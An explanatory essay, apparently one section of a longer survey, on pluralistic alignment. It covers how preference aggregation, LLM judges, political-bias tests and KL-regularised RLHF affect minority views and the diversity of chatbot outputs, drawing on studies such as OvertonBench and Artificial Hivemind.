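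When majority preferences don't form a cycle, Nash learning is no better for minorities. In the example with three groups, it always gives B, because a majority prefers B to each of the other answers. If there are only two answers and 60 of 100 people prefer A to B, it always gives A.

Consensus-weighted training keeps a single model but gives nearly even votes less influence on it. *FGD-Align* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) converts each rater's judgment into a range of numbers, centred on 0.1 for "B is clearly better", 0.5 for a tie and 0.9 for "A is clearly better". It combines these ranges into one number, μ (mu), for each pair of answers, and trains the model on μ instead of the share of raters who voted for A. A strong consensus for A therefore pulls the model firmly towards A, while a μ of 0.5 teaches it to treat the answers alike. The team reports that the method outperformed other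 training methods on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and preserved minority preferences better.

Both the method and the test treat disagreement in ways that a minority might object to. When raters judge several qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, μ gives more weight to the ones they agree about and less to the ones they dispute. On divided pairs, the test gives the best score to a model whose probability is 0.5, so if people split 75 to 25, a model that predicts 75% scores worse than one that predicts an even split.

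### Choosing a rule openly

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should choose their aggregation rule deliberately, using social choice theory. Ordinary training already combines people's preferences, but the method is hard to see and nobody chose it for its fairness. They expect an explicit process to consider more people's views, catch errors that a narrower group would miss, and make the resulting system more widely accepted. The theory also provides tests for a rule, such as whether duplicate options can change the winner and whether people can gain by misreporting their preferences.

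One proposal needs only a small change to normal practice. Several people rank the same set of answers, instead of one person as is often the case now, and the developer combines their rankings using a rule it has chosen and can publish. The reward model then learns from the combined ranking. Another proposal, similar to Jury Learning, is to predict how a representative sample of everyone affected would rate the answers, and combine the predicted ratings.

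An objection is that no rule can recover preferences that nobody collected. Suppose group 2 values the long answer at 4 instead of 10. Its ranking and every vote stay the same, but C's mean drops from 4.5 to 2.4, and B now has the highest mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that no method can always recover the order of mean values from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

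Separate comparisons from different people also lose information about rankings. Imagine that 35% of users rank the answers B, A, C, another 35% rank them C, A, B, 20% rank them B, C, A, and 10% rank them A, B, C. Every pairwise vote is the same as in the original example, but 55% of users now rank B first, up from 20%. A developer with only one comparison from each person couldn't tell which answer has the most first choices.

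Conitzer and colleagues can reply that social choice theory also covers what and whom to ask, so the objection is a reason to apply it earlier. Some of the missing information is easy to collect. According to Halpern and colleagues, under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per person instead of one are enough to work out the types of people and how common each type is. The time someone takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel. Neither method would help the low-income students if the company surveyed only its existing customers and few of them were poor.

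## Three kinds of pluralism and how judges score them

An aggregation rule produces one winning answer, or one mix of answers, for everybody. Developers can also try to build a model that keeps several views available. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguished three ways to do this, and most later research uses its terms.

Their definitions depend on the difference between correct and reasonable answers. A correct answer is one that someone can conclusively verify, or that an overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds would accept. A reasonable answer is one that has suggestive but inconclusive evidence behind it, or that a large part of the population agrees with. Developers may add limits, such as safety rules. All the reasonable answers to a question form its Overton window, a term political scientists use for the range of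 policies the public finds acceptable at a given time.

- Overton pluralism: one answer sets out the range of reasonable views.
- Steerable pluralism: the model can faithfully take up a given perspective on request.
- Distributional pluralism: across many samples, the model gives views in the proportions found in a stated population.

### Is it wrong to eat meat?

Suppose 60% of a country's people think eating meat is fine, 25% accept it only if the animals lived well, and 15% think it is wrong.

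An Overton-pluralistic model would explain all three positions to everyone who asks. It fails if it leaves one out, but it can also include too much. For example, whether plants are a reliable source of vitamin B12 has a correct answer, so presenting two sides would create a false balance. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that models could state how much support each view has, but add that current models struggle with this.

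A steerable model would answer as a Jain or a cattle farmer might if the user asked it to. The usual failure is a stereotype, such as a farmer who doesn't care how animals are treated. Developers also have to decide which perspectives the model should refuse to adopt.

If asked the question in 100 separate conversations, a distributionally pluralistic model would produce about 60 answers that eating meat is fine, about 25 that it is acceptable on conditions and about 15 that it is wrong. This is useful for trying out a survey before paying for one, but less useful to a person who wants advice, because each user gets one view at random. The model would also repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them. It needs a stated population to match, since the right proportions for India would be wrong for Argentina.

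### Passing one test and failing another

A model that always explains all three positions is Overton-pluralistic but not distributionally pluralistic, because hardly anyone in the population would answer that way. The reverse is true of a model that states one view at a time, each as often as people in the population hold it. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that training a chatbot tends to replace varied short answers with longer ones that combine the content of several. The same training can therefore reduce distributional pluralism and increase Overton pluralism. A fully steerable model could still say that eating meat is fine whenever nobody asks for a particular perspective.

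A good score on one kind of pluralism can hide a failure. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size, with 80% of people choosing an option in one and 20% in the other. A model that swaps the two groups' figures gets both groups badly wrong but still matches the overall population figure of 50% exactly. In another example, people split 70%, 20% and 10% between three answers, and the model splits 70%, 30% and 0%. The model never gives the smallest group's answer, even though only a tenth of its answers are misplaced.

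### What a judge can see in one answer

An LLM judge that scores one answer at a time can't detect distributional pluralism, whatever its rubric. Suppose it gives the three views on meat 9, 8 and 7 points. A model that reproduces the population's proportions will average

0.60 × 9 + 0.25 × 8 + 0.15 × 7 = 8.45

and a model that always says eating meat is fine will average 9. If the judge gives all three views 8 points, every possible mixture averages 8. An average of separate scores is always highest for a model that gives only the top-scoring answer, or else ties, so no scoring scheme can make the right mixture the single best one.

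To test for distributional pluralism, researchers have to collect many answers to the same question. A judge can sort the answers by the view they express, and a program can then compare each view's share with survey results. *Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread* takes a related approach to open-ended questions, estimating the space of human responses and checking which regions a model's outputs cover. Small samples are a problem for both methods. If a model expresses a view 15% of the time, the share in a sample of 100 answers will typically be off by three or four percentage points.

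Steerable pluralism is visible in one answer only if the judge knows which perspective the user asked for, and even then an exaggerated answer may look like a faithful one. Wu and Bodhwani therefore compare the model with real members of the group before and after steering:

improvement = distance before steering − distance after steering

When Durmus and colleagues asked a model to answer as a Russian would about sex between unmarried adults, its probability for "morally unacceptable" went from 30 percentage points below the real Russian share to 43 above it, so the error on this option grew by 13 points. A judge with the same stereotype of Russians would probably have approved of the change.

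### Jury-pluralistic benchmarks

Sorensen and colleagues also proposed benchmarks that are pluralistic themselves. In a jury-pluralistic benchmark, every member of a chosen jury gives each answer a score, and a welfare function combines the scores. The jury can be a representative sample of a country, or it can include extra members of a group that the developer wants to protect. One family of welfare functions has a setting, α (alpha), for how much inequality matters:

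welfare = ((j₁^(1−α) + … + jₙ^(1−α)) / n)^(1/(1−α))

Here j₁ to jₙ are the jurors' scores. When α is 0, the formula gives the ordinary mean. As α rises, low scores count for more, and in the limit only the lowest score matters. The formula is undefined when α is 1, so the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of the scores) replaces it.

Suppose three jurors give answer X scores of 9, 9 and 2, and give answer Y a 6 each.

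| Welfare function | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (α = 0) | 6.7 | 6 |
| Geometric mean (α = 1) | 5.5 | 6 |
| Lowest score (α → ∞) | 2 | 6 |
| Jurors who score it above 5 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The answers tie when α is about 0.6. Since the benchmark measures each juror separately, anyone with the scores can recompute the result using a different α.

The method needs a lot of data about each juror, and it assumes that one person's 6 means the same as another's. Developers may have to train models to predict jurors' scores, as in Jury Learning, but Sorensen and colleagues would prefer that people check the final evaluation. A high welfare score also doesn't make an answer Overton-pluralistic, since "Eat whatever suits you" might get a 6 from all three jurors without explaining anyone's view.

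### Checking answers against a list of values

In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) built a system for all three kinds of pluralism. They trained six small models on left-wing, centrist and right-wing news and social media. For an Overton-pluralistic answer, each small model comments on the question and a larger model summarises the comments. For a steerable answer, the larger model picks the comment that best fits the requested perspective. For distributional pluralism, the system averages the answer probabilities that result from each comment, weighted by the size of the community each small model represents.

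To score Overton pluralism, the team used Value Kaleidoscope, a collection of situations with lists of relevant values. An entailment model, which decides whether one text follows from another, measured the share of listed values that each answer reflected. The system increased this share by an average of 68.5%. Five people and GPT-4 also compared pairs of answers and chose the more pluralistic one. Both the people and GPT-4 usually preferred the system's answers, and the people agreed with one another moderately (kappa = 0.47).

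VITAL, a 2025 benchmark by Shetty and colleagues, used the same two methods. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, object that neither method establishes the range of human views. An answer can win a comparison by mentioning two views when the other mentions one, even if people hold six. The list of values doesn't solve this, because a language model wrote it, although people reviewed it afterwards. An entailment model may also count a view as covered when the answer mentions it only to dismiss it. For example, vegetarians would hardly feel represented by an answer that says some people oppose meat out of sentimentality.

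### Asking people whether an answer represents them

Poole-Dayan and colleagues built a benchmark, OvertonBench, from people's statements. They recruited 1,208 people, representative of the United States by age, gender, ethnicity and political party, and used 60 questions on subjects such as politics, religion and family. Each person answered three questions in a few sentences. For each question, they then rated from 1 to 5 how well each of eight models' answers represented their perspective, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

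Software grouped the participants by their votes, and the team treated each group as one viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if the people in that group give it an average of at least 4. The score for a question is

coverage = viewpoints covered / all viewpoints

On gun control, for example, the participants formed six groups. An answer that satisfied the 61% who wanted stricter laws and a group of about 5% with a mixed position would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights groups by size, so the same answer would score 0.66.

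The models averaged 0.39, and all eight models' answers combined covered only 0.69. On the weighted version, every model except DeepSeek V3 scored lower than a hypothetical answer that satisfied only the largest group on each question.

These scores don't necessarily mean that the models left views out. Someone who thinks eating meat is wrong may give a low rating to an answer that explains both that view and the opposite view well, so it is unclear whether any answer could score close to 1. Also, about 60 people answered each question, so a group of 5% has about three members, and one member's rating could decide whether the answer counts as covering the group's view.

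### Replacing the participants with a judge

New models appear too often for researchers to repeat such a survey for each one, so the team tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict the ratings on the 15 most political questions. The judge received a participant's written view and that person's ratings of the other models' answers. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. Averaging the person's other ratings gave an error of 0.70, so the judge added little to what the participants had already provided.

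The main result is a correlation of 0.88 between the human ranking of the models and the judge's ranking. To calculate it, the team replaced the human ratings of one model at a time with predictions, kept the human ratings of the other seven, and averaged the results. The table shows the scores for all eight models.

| Model | Human ratings | Gemini's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.358 | 0.299 |
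| DeepSeek R1 | 0.309 | 0.262 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.289 | 0.226 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.282 | 0.292 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.268 | 0.197 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.261 | 0.254 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.226 | 0.329 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.219 | 0.224 |

If we rank all eight models by the predictions, the correlation with the human ranking is only 0.26, and Claude goes from seventh place to first. The 0.88 is relevant to a developer adding one new model to a list that people have already rated, but it doesn't show that the judge could rank a set of models without human ratings.

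### Views from online discussions

In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) took their range of views from Reddit. Their dataset, WildSCOPE, has about 1,200 discussions on economics, politics and everyday moral conflicts. Their method, PluralEval, splits the comments into single claims, groups the claims into viewpoints, and uses a language model to identify which viewpoints an answer contains. They found that models covered fewer viewpoints once the user had revealed a belief. A user who mentions being a vegetarian, for example, might read less about the case for eating meat.

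When reviewers asked how reliable the matching was, the team had two people check 100 of the judge's decisions, half of them matches. They agreed with the judge on 80%, a kappa of about 0.6. In most of its errors, the judge was too lenient and accepted an opinion that was on the same topic as the one in the answer but subtly different. The researchers argue that this doesn't affect comparisons between models, because the judge was lenient with all of them. But leniency probably helps a model that writes in generalities more than one that states each view precisely.

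A reviewer also asked for evidence that people would see higher-scoring answers as more pluralistic. The researchers replied that this is hard to test because raters would have to know every viewpoint in the discussion. OvertonBench avoids this difficulty by asking each person only about their own view.

### Training a model to cover more views

Developers can also use coverage as a training reward. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small models to list perspectives on a situation and then summarise them. A separate model compared the list with reference perspectives, and each perspective could match only one reference. Models could earn up to 1.5 points for coverage, 0.3 for avoiding repetition and 0.2 for correct formatting.

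Without the reward for avoiding repetition, answers kept getting longer during training, because a longer list has more chances of matching something. The reward stabilised their length without lowering coverage.

The trained version of Qwen3-8B scored 47.2 on coverage of the reference perspectives, compared with 27.3 for the untrained model when prompted to give several views. GPT-5.4, a much larger model, scored 39.2 with the same kind of prompt. GPT-5.4 also served as a judge, but it rated qualities such as clarity and depth, not coverage.

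The reference perspectives came from a collection that a language model had written and people had reviewed. Where there were fewer than five, Fu and colleagues used another model to add more. On an adapted version of OvertonBench, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.337 to 0.428, but GPT-5.4 scored 0.441. The trained model's lead over GPT-5.4 therefore disappeared when the test no longer used the kind of list it had trained on.

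### Tests of political even-handedness

AI companies use similar methods to test for political bias. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had shown less political bias than its earlier models in the company's own tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). Anthropic published its own test in November, while the Trump administration was campaigning against what it called "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025).

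Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. The prompts in a pair make the same kind of request from opposite sides, for example for an essay defending Democratic or Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers by three criteria:

- Even-handedness: both answers are helpful and similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence.
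- Opposing perspectives: the answer acknowledges counterarguments.
- Refusals: the model declines to help.

The Claude grader gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 97% on even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%, so it did not rank Claude first. Despite its high even-handedness score, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views in only 35% of its answers, which shows how different the two criteria are. Even-handedness is close to steerable pluralism with two perspectives, while acknowledging the other side within one answer is a step towards Overton pluralism.

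Anthropic had other models grade a sample of the answers. On even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. Human graders in a similar test agreed on 85%, and Anthropic concluded that models were much more consistent. But most pairs passed. If each grader passed 90% of them, roughly the average of the six scores, two graders would agree on 82% by chance, and 92% agreement would mean a kappa of only 0.56. The graders also applied the rubric differently. *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer just said that the issue was complex, while Claude failed it. The difference was largest for Llama 4.

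Anthropic reported how often models agreed with one another and how often people agreed with one another, but not how often models agreed with people. That comparison matters because Anthropic wants Claude to describe each side's views in ways that side would "recognize and support", and people on that side can best judge whether it does. Scoring paired answers on whether they offer similar evidence can also conflict with accuracy. If research supports one policy claim much better than its opposite, an honest pair of answers will be unequal and may lose marks.

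Poole-Dayan and colleagues found weak evidence that neutrality and pluralism differ in practice. Human raters in another study tended to see more political slant in the models whose answers covered more viewpoints. The correlation was −0.41, but with only seven models it could easily be due to chance.

### The circularity objection

Measuring coverage requires a list of reasonable views. If a language model writes the list or decides what belongs on it, the test measures how well one model's answer matches the views another model selected. An answer loses no points for omitting a view that is also missing from the list.

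Wu and Bodhwani recommend pairing coverage with validity, the share of an answer's views that are on the list, so that a model can't raise its score by inventing positions. This makes an incomplete list more harmful. Suppose people hold ten reasonable views on a question and the judge's list contains six. An answer with five of those six has a coverage of 0.83, although it contains only half of the ten views. If the answer adds one of the four views missing from the list, its coverage stays the same and its validity drops from 1 to 0.83, so the test penalises the model for representing people whose views the list omits.

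Adding judges from other companies helps little, since Kohli found that judges from different companies often make the same mistakes. The 92% agreement between Claude and GPT-5 could partly reflect a shared standard for balanced answers.

A better remedy is to build the list from people's own statements. OvertonBench does this most thoroughly, because the people who hold a view also decide whether an answer represents it. The judge only has to predict their ratings, and researchers can check its predictions. In PluralEval, the judge still decides what counts as a match, but people can check its decisions too. Wu and Bodhwani advise checking judges against people, especially on views the judge is unlikely to recognize.

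Human statements also have gaps. OvertonBench has only American participants, and Reddit users are disproportionately male. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a list of views leaves out the social positions they come from, and asks who considers a view reasonable. A butcher and a nurse might both say that eating meat is fine but have different reasons, which a single entry in a list would hide.

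A list built from people's statements also includes their views whether or not they are reasonable. OvertonBench counts every group that its software finds. This does little harm because its makers deliberately chose questions about values. But on a question with a correct answer, a model being tested would lose marks for leaving out a popular falsehood. To prevent this, someone has to remove false claims from the list, and if a language model does it, that model's judgment of what is reasonable again determines the range of views.

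## Consistent scoring and the diversity of outputs

A judge can accept several reasonable views and still score them erratically, and much of the work on LLM judges aims to make their scores more consistent. Consistent scores make comparisons more reliable. Suppose the true average scores of two chatbots differ by 0.3 on a ten-point scale, and the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of 2. With 100 ratings per chatbot, the worse one gets the higher average score 14% of the time, and two such tests produce different winners 25% of the time. Halving the standard deviation cuts these figures to 2% and 3%. Without that reduction, a team would need 400 ratings per chatbot to get the same reliability.

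Consistent scoring also makes comparisons fairer. If a harsh rater marks one chatbot and a lenient rater marks another, part of the gap between the chatbots' scores comes from the raters, and nothing of value is lost by removing that part. But the methods that remove it can also remove differences of taste and value.

### Rubrics and averages

A strict rubric specifies what raters should look for and how much each criterion counts. Suppose answer X gets 5 for accuracy and 2 for warmth, and answer Y gets 4 and 5. A rater who gives accuracy nine times as much weight as warmth prefers X, by 4.7 to 4.1. One who weights them equally prefers Y, by 4.5 to 3.5. These raters agree on how accurate and warm each answer is and differ only in how they weight the two qualities, but a rubric with fixed weights makes them choose the same answer. Developers can avoid this by keeping a separate score for each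 criterion and letting users apply their own weights.

Averaging hides disagreement because ratings of 1, 3 and 5 have the same mean as three ratings of 3. Majority voting over repeated runs of one judge hides even more. If a judge picks A in 60% of its runs, the majority of 101 runs will be A 98% of the time. This is an improvement if A is the correct solution to an equation and the other runs were mistakes. But if the 60% happens to match the share of people who prefer A, the vote removes the only sign that the other 40% disagree.

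### Markdown and length

Debiasing means correcting a judge for features of an answer that should not affect the verdict, so somebody has to decide which features those are. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared nine strategies, including an uncorrected baseline, on five judges in experiments run in 2025. To test for style bias, Soumik used pairs of answers to 50 questions. Both answers in a pair had the same content, but one was in plain prose and the other in Markdown, a simple code for headings, bold text and lists. The expected verdict was always a tie, and the measure was

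style bias = share of verdicts for Markdown − share of verdicts for prose

The baseline figures were 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Bias towards the answer that came first was no more than 0.04 for any model.

To find out whether readers share the preference for Markdown, Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the two versions of each of 30 answers. One chose Markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Soumik excluded another volunteer whose choices were clearly noise, since they had picked "Response 1" 30 times in a row.

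The four judges evidently like Markdown more than these two readers do. But neither reader ever called a tie, so the "unbiased" verdict matches neither of them. By Soumik's formula, the reader who chose Markdown 63% of the time has a style bias of 0.26, more than GPT-4o. The two readers also picked the same version in only 53% of pairs. Soumik takes this to mean that the choice is ambiguous, but the readers could equally have different tastes. Zhang and colleagues' study of diverging preferences also found that people often disagree about format. Correcting style bias to zero would treat some of those people's preferences as mistakes.

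Style bias also varied by topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude preferred Markdown in every maths pair, but in creative writing their style bias was only 0.25 and 0, respectively. Soumik allows that the judges may prefer Markdown in technical answers because it makes them easier to read, but the study of human readers was too small to check this.

Soumik recommends that benchmarks standardise formatting before judging or instruct the judge to ignore it. That makes sense for a test of what two chatbots know, but formatting can affect which answer is more useful. Someone cooking from a recipe may need numbered steps, and someone using a screen reader may prefer sentences to a table. Once a developer has stripped out the formatting, the judge can't reward a chatbot for choosing the right format.

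A judging strategy can also improve agreement with people without reducing bias. The most effective strategy for Claude combined a rubric with step-by-step reasoning and ran each comparison twice, with the answers swapped. It raised Claude's agreement with human votes on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%, but Claude's style bias rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. Reasoning alone lowered the bias to 0.49 and raised agreement to 65.2%. Part of the gain in agreement from reasoning alone may have come from calling fewer ties. Claude called 98 ties in 400 comparisons without reasoning, almost exactly as many as people did, but only 14 with it.

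Swapping the answers and recording a tie whenever the two verdicts conflicted made judges less accurate when one answer was clearly better. On LLMBar, a test in which the worse answer has superficially attractive features, every judge's accuracy fell by between 1.5 and 11 percentage points because the rule turned some correct verdicts into ties.

Length raises the same question as Markdown. In another 50 pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, with no new facts and almost three times the length on average. Three judges tended to prefer the longer version, Claude leaned towards the shorter one, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. All five nearly always preferred a complete answer to one that stopped 40% of the way through, so they were not judging by length alone. A correction for length would stop chatbots from winning through padding, but it could also count against the reader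 who wants several paragraphs on whether to give a gold or a silver necklace.

### Leaving out divided items

The quickest way to raise agreement among raters is to delete the items they disagree on. Suppose raters agree 95% of the time on 70 items and 55% of the time on another 30, so that overall agreement is 83%. Dropping the 30 divided items raises it to 95%, even though the raters are no more careful than before.

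The original release of HelpSteer2, for example, left out examples with high disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues could study them only because the dataset's makers helped to publish the individual ratings. Deleting such examples removes some mistakes and misunderstood questions, but also many of the cases in which people want different amounts of detail or different layouts.

A reward model trained only on items where raters agreed still has to score the kinds of answers they disagreed about. If raters agreed that long answers to medical questions were better, for example, the model may also give higher scores to long answers about necklaces. The developer will see no warning, because the items that divided raters have probably been removed from the test set too.

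### From 60–40 to 98–2

So far, a consistent judge has only hidden the minority's preference. Training can remove it from what a chatbot writes. Developers usually train a chatbot to earn a high reward while staying close to the model they started from, called the reference model:

objective = average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the reference probability. It is zero if the models are identical. The number β (beta) sets how strongly training penalises departures from the reference. (It is unrelated to the β in the work on distortion, which described how reliably people choose.)

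The best possible solution has a simple form, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines:

new probability of an answer ∝ reference probability × exp(reward / β)

To see why, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from answer B to answer A. The average reward rises in proportion to the gap rA − rB. The penalty changes in proportion to β times the difference between log(new odds of A over B) and log(reference odds). At the best solution the two changes cancel, so

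new odds = reference odds × exp((rA − rB) / β)

If 60% of people prefer A, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. This example assumes the reference model gives A and B equally often. With β = 1, the odds of A become 1.5 to 1, and the trained model gives A 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, the exponent is ten times as large, so the odds become 1.5 to the power of 10, about 58 to 1, and the model gives A 98% of the time. The table also shows results for reference models that already favour one answer.

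| β | Start: A 50% | Start: A 20% | Start: A 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 27% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 36% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 65% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 94% | 99.6% |

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse. With no penalty, even a 51 to 49 majority for A makes the best model give A every time. They note that the trained model matches people's votes only if β is 1 and the reference model gives all answers equal probability, which no real language model does. In their experiments, a reference model often assigned a vastly higher probability to one of two random answers than to the other. Length may be part of the reason, because every extra word multiplies an answer's probability by another number below 1.

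The calculation assumes that the rewards reproduce the votes exactly, that training reaches the best solution, and that the model can produce any mixture of answers. Real training often stops early, which leaves more of the original variety. A and B can stand for two kinds of answer instead of two exact texts, but only if all answers of one kind receive the same reward. The value of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

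The calculation is too optimistic in one respect, because a reward model trained on pooled labels may not learn the 60–40 split. The one that Zhang and colleagues trained on MultiPref gave the answer it scored higher an average probability of 80% on divided pairs. For a pair at exactly 80%, the odds are 4 to 1, and with β = 0.1 they become about a million to one.

Giving equally good answers equal rewards doesn't restore variety either. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) note that if two answers earn equal rewards, training leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, whatever the value of β. If the reference model gives one answer 5% of the time and the other 95%, the trained model will too. They conclude that collapse results from the objective itself, not from a fault in the training procedure. Their remedy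 raises the reward of good answers that the reference model rarely gives, so that the best solution gives all the good answers equal probability.

Xiao and colleagues changed the penalty instead. Their version rewards the model for spreading its probability widely, and its best solution is a 60–40 split from any starting point. Applied to all possible text, it made one small model write gibberish, because it gave some probability to every string of words and nearly all of them are meaningless. A modified version kept the usual penalty for answers to which the reference model gave very low probability. For Llama-2-7B, it reduced a measure of the mismatch between the model's outputs and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57.

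Whether a chatbot should split its answers 60–40 at all is a separate question. Under such a split, called distributional pluralism, each user gets one of the two answers by chance.

### A preference for the familiar

The ratings can also narrow a model's answers when nobody prefers one view to another. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that raters favour text that sounds familiar, a tendency they call typicality bias. Psychologists have long found that people like things more when they have come across them before or can process them easily.

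To test the idea, the team took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The team then measured how probable each answer was according to two base models, which were trained only to continue text and so give typical phrasing a high probability. Raters found the more typical answers more helpful. The estimated weight of typicality, α, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other, where zero would mean no effect.

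If the reward contains this bias, the best solution for two equally good answers changes to

new probability ∝ (reference probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose a base model has two equally good jokes about coffee and tells the first 80% of the time. If α equals β, then γ is 2 and the trained model tells it 94% of the time. The bias acts as a tie-breaker that always favours the more predictable joke. (Developers can't put 0.57 straight into this formula, because the team estimated it from the average probability per word and the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.)

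Calling this preference a bias requires the same judgment as with Markdown. The pairs matched only on correctness, so a typical sentence may also be clearer than an unusual one. Familiar wording could be what a reader needs in an explanation of a tax form, but it is a weaker reason to prefer one poem over another.

Collecting more ratings wouldn't help, since every new batch would contain the same preference. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes this point, but also reports that models' answers can be more varied than the human texts they are meant to match, depending on the model and the dataset.

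### How alike are chatbots' answers?

The best-known evidence of uniform outputs comes from the *Artificial Hivemind* study. The study also used its collection of prompts, Infinity-Chat, to test judges on answers that people disagreed about. Jiang and colleagues had more than 70 language models respond to 100 open-ended prompts, 50 times each. They converted every response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and measured the similarity between embeddings on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction.

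For 79% of the combinations of model and prompt, the average similarity among the 50 responses was above 0.8. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began a description of phone cases with "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models produced the same motto when asked for one about success and wealth, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". In the study's most prominent example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and the responses seemed to form two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

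A figure of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a comparison. Jiang and colleagues reported a similarity of between 0.1 and 0.2 for random pairs of responses, but most of these pairs were responses to different prompts. A blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph about oxygen will have little in common whoever writes them.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, used a stricter comparison. They took pairs of original responses from 43 of the models that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. They identified these pairs in two ways, by having Claude Fable 5 label each response's main idea and by automatically grouping the responses' embeddings.

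| Pairs of responses | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (labelled by Claude) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (automatic grouping) | 0.72 | 32% |

Much of the apparent uniformity therefore comes from answering the same question in the same format, but some remains. Jiang and colleagues found that 61% of same-prompt pairs had a similarity above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. The stricter comparison may also understate the uniformity, since language models wrote the different-idea pairs too and may share a style that people would not.

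The reanalysis did not support the division into two groups of metaphors, but the responses still varied little. In the original responses, 90% compared time to a river and only 3% to weaving. Fifteen newer models used the river in 81% of their responses and a wide range of rarer comparisons in the rest. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

Nobody has shown how varied people's answers would be. Writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a group of people might often do so too. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small sample from crowdworkers but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of it. Another of the original tests also lacks a human comparison. Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar of 1,250 responses to a prompt and found that they came from about eight of the 25 models.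 They would all have come from one model if the models were completely distinct, and from about 22 if the models were impossible to tell apart. Nobody knows what the number would be for 25 independent human writers.

### Asking for variety

Jiang and colleagues pointed to training as a remedy, partly because the sampling method they tried, min-p, had not solved the problem. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that no one has shown that min-p increases variety, so its failure is little evidence about other changes that developers could make without retraining. Schaeffer and colleagues also tried five new wordings of the request for a metaphor. The wording that worked best on most of their measures began "You are a poet known for startling, unexpected imagery that avoids clichés".

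Every new wording made the embeddings more varied. Among responses that expressed an identifiable idea, the share with the most common one fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest wordings. But the effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight than common ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and that increase could easily be chance. The share of responses the labelling model couldn't classify roughly doubled, to between 39% and 45%. Some of these may have been original and others merely obscure, but the team did not test their quality.

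Verbalized Sampling is a more specific request, in which the user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of one joke. Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that a trained model's most likely response to a request for one joke is the most typical joke, while its most likely response to a request for five with probabilities is a spread of jokes similar to what the base model would produce. Users can get stranger responses by asking for ones with a probability below 0.10. In creative writing, the method's outputs were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests, and the method recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. More capable models benefited more.

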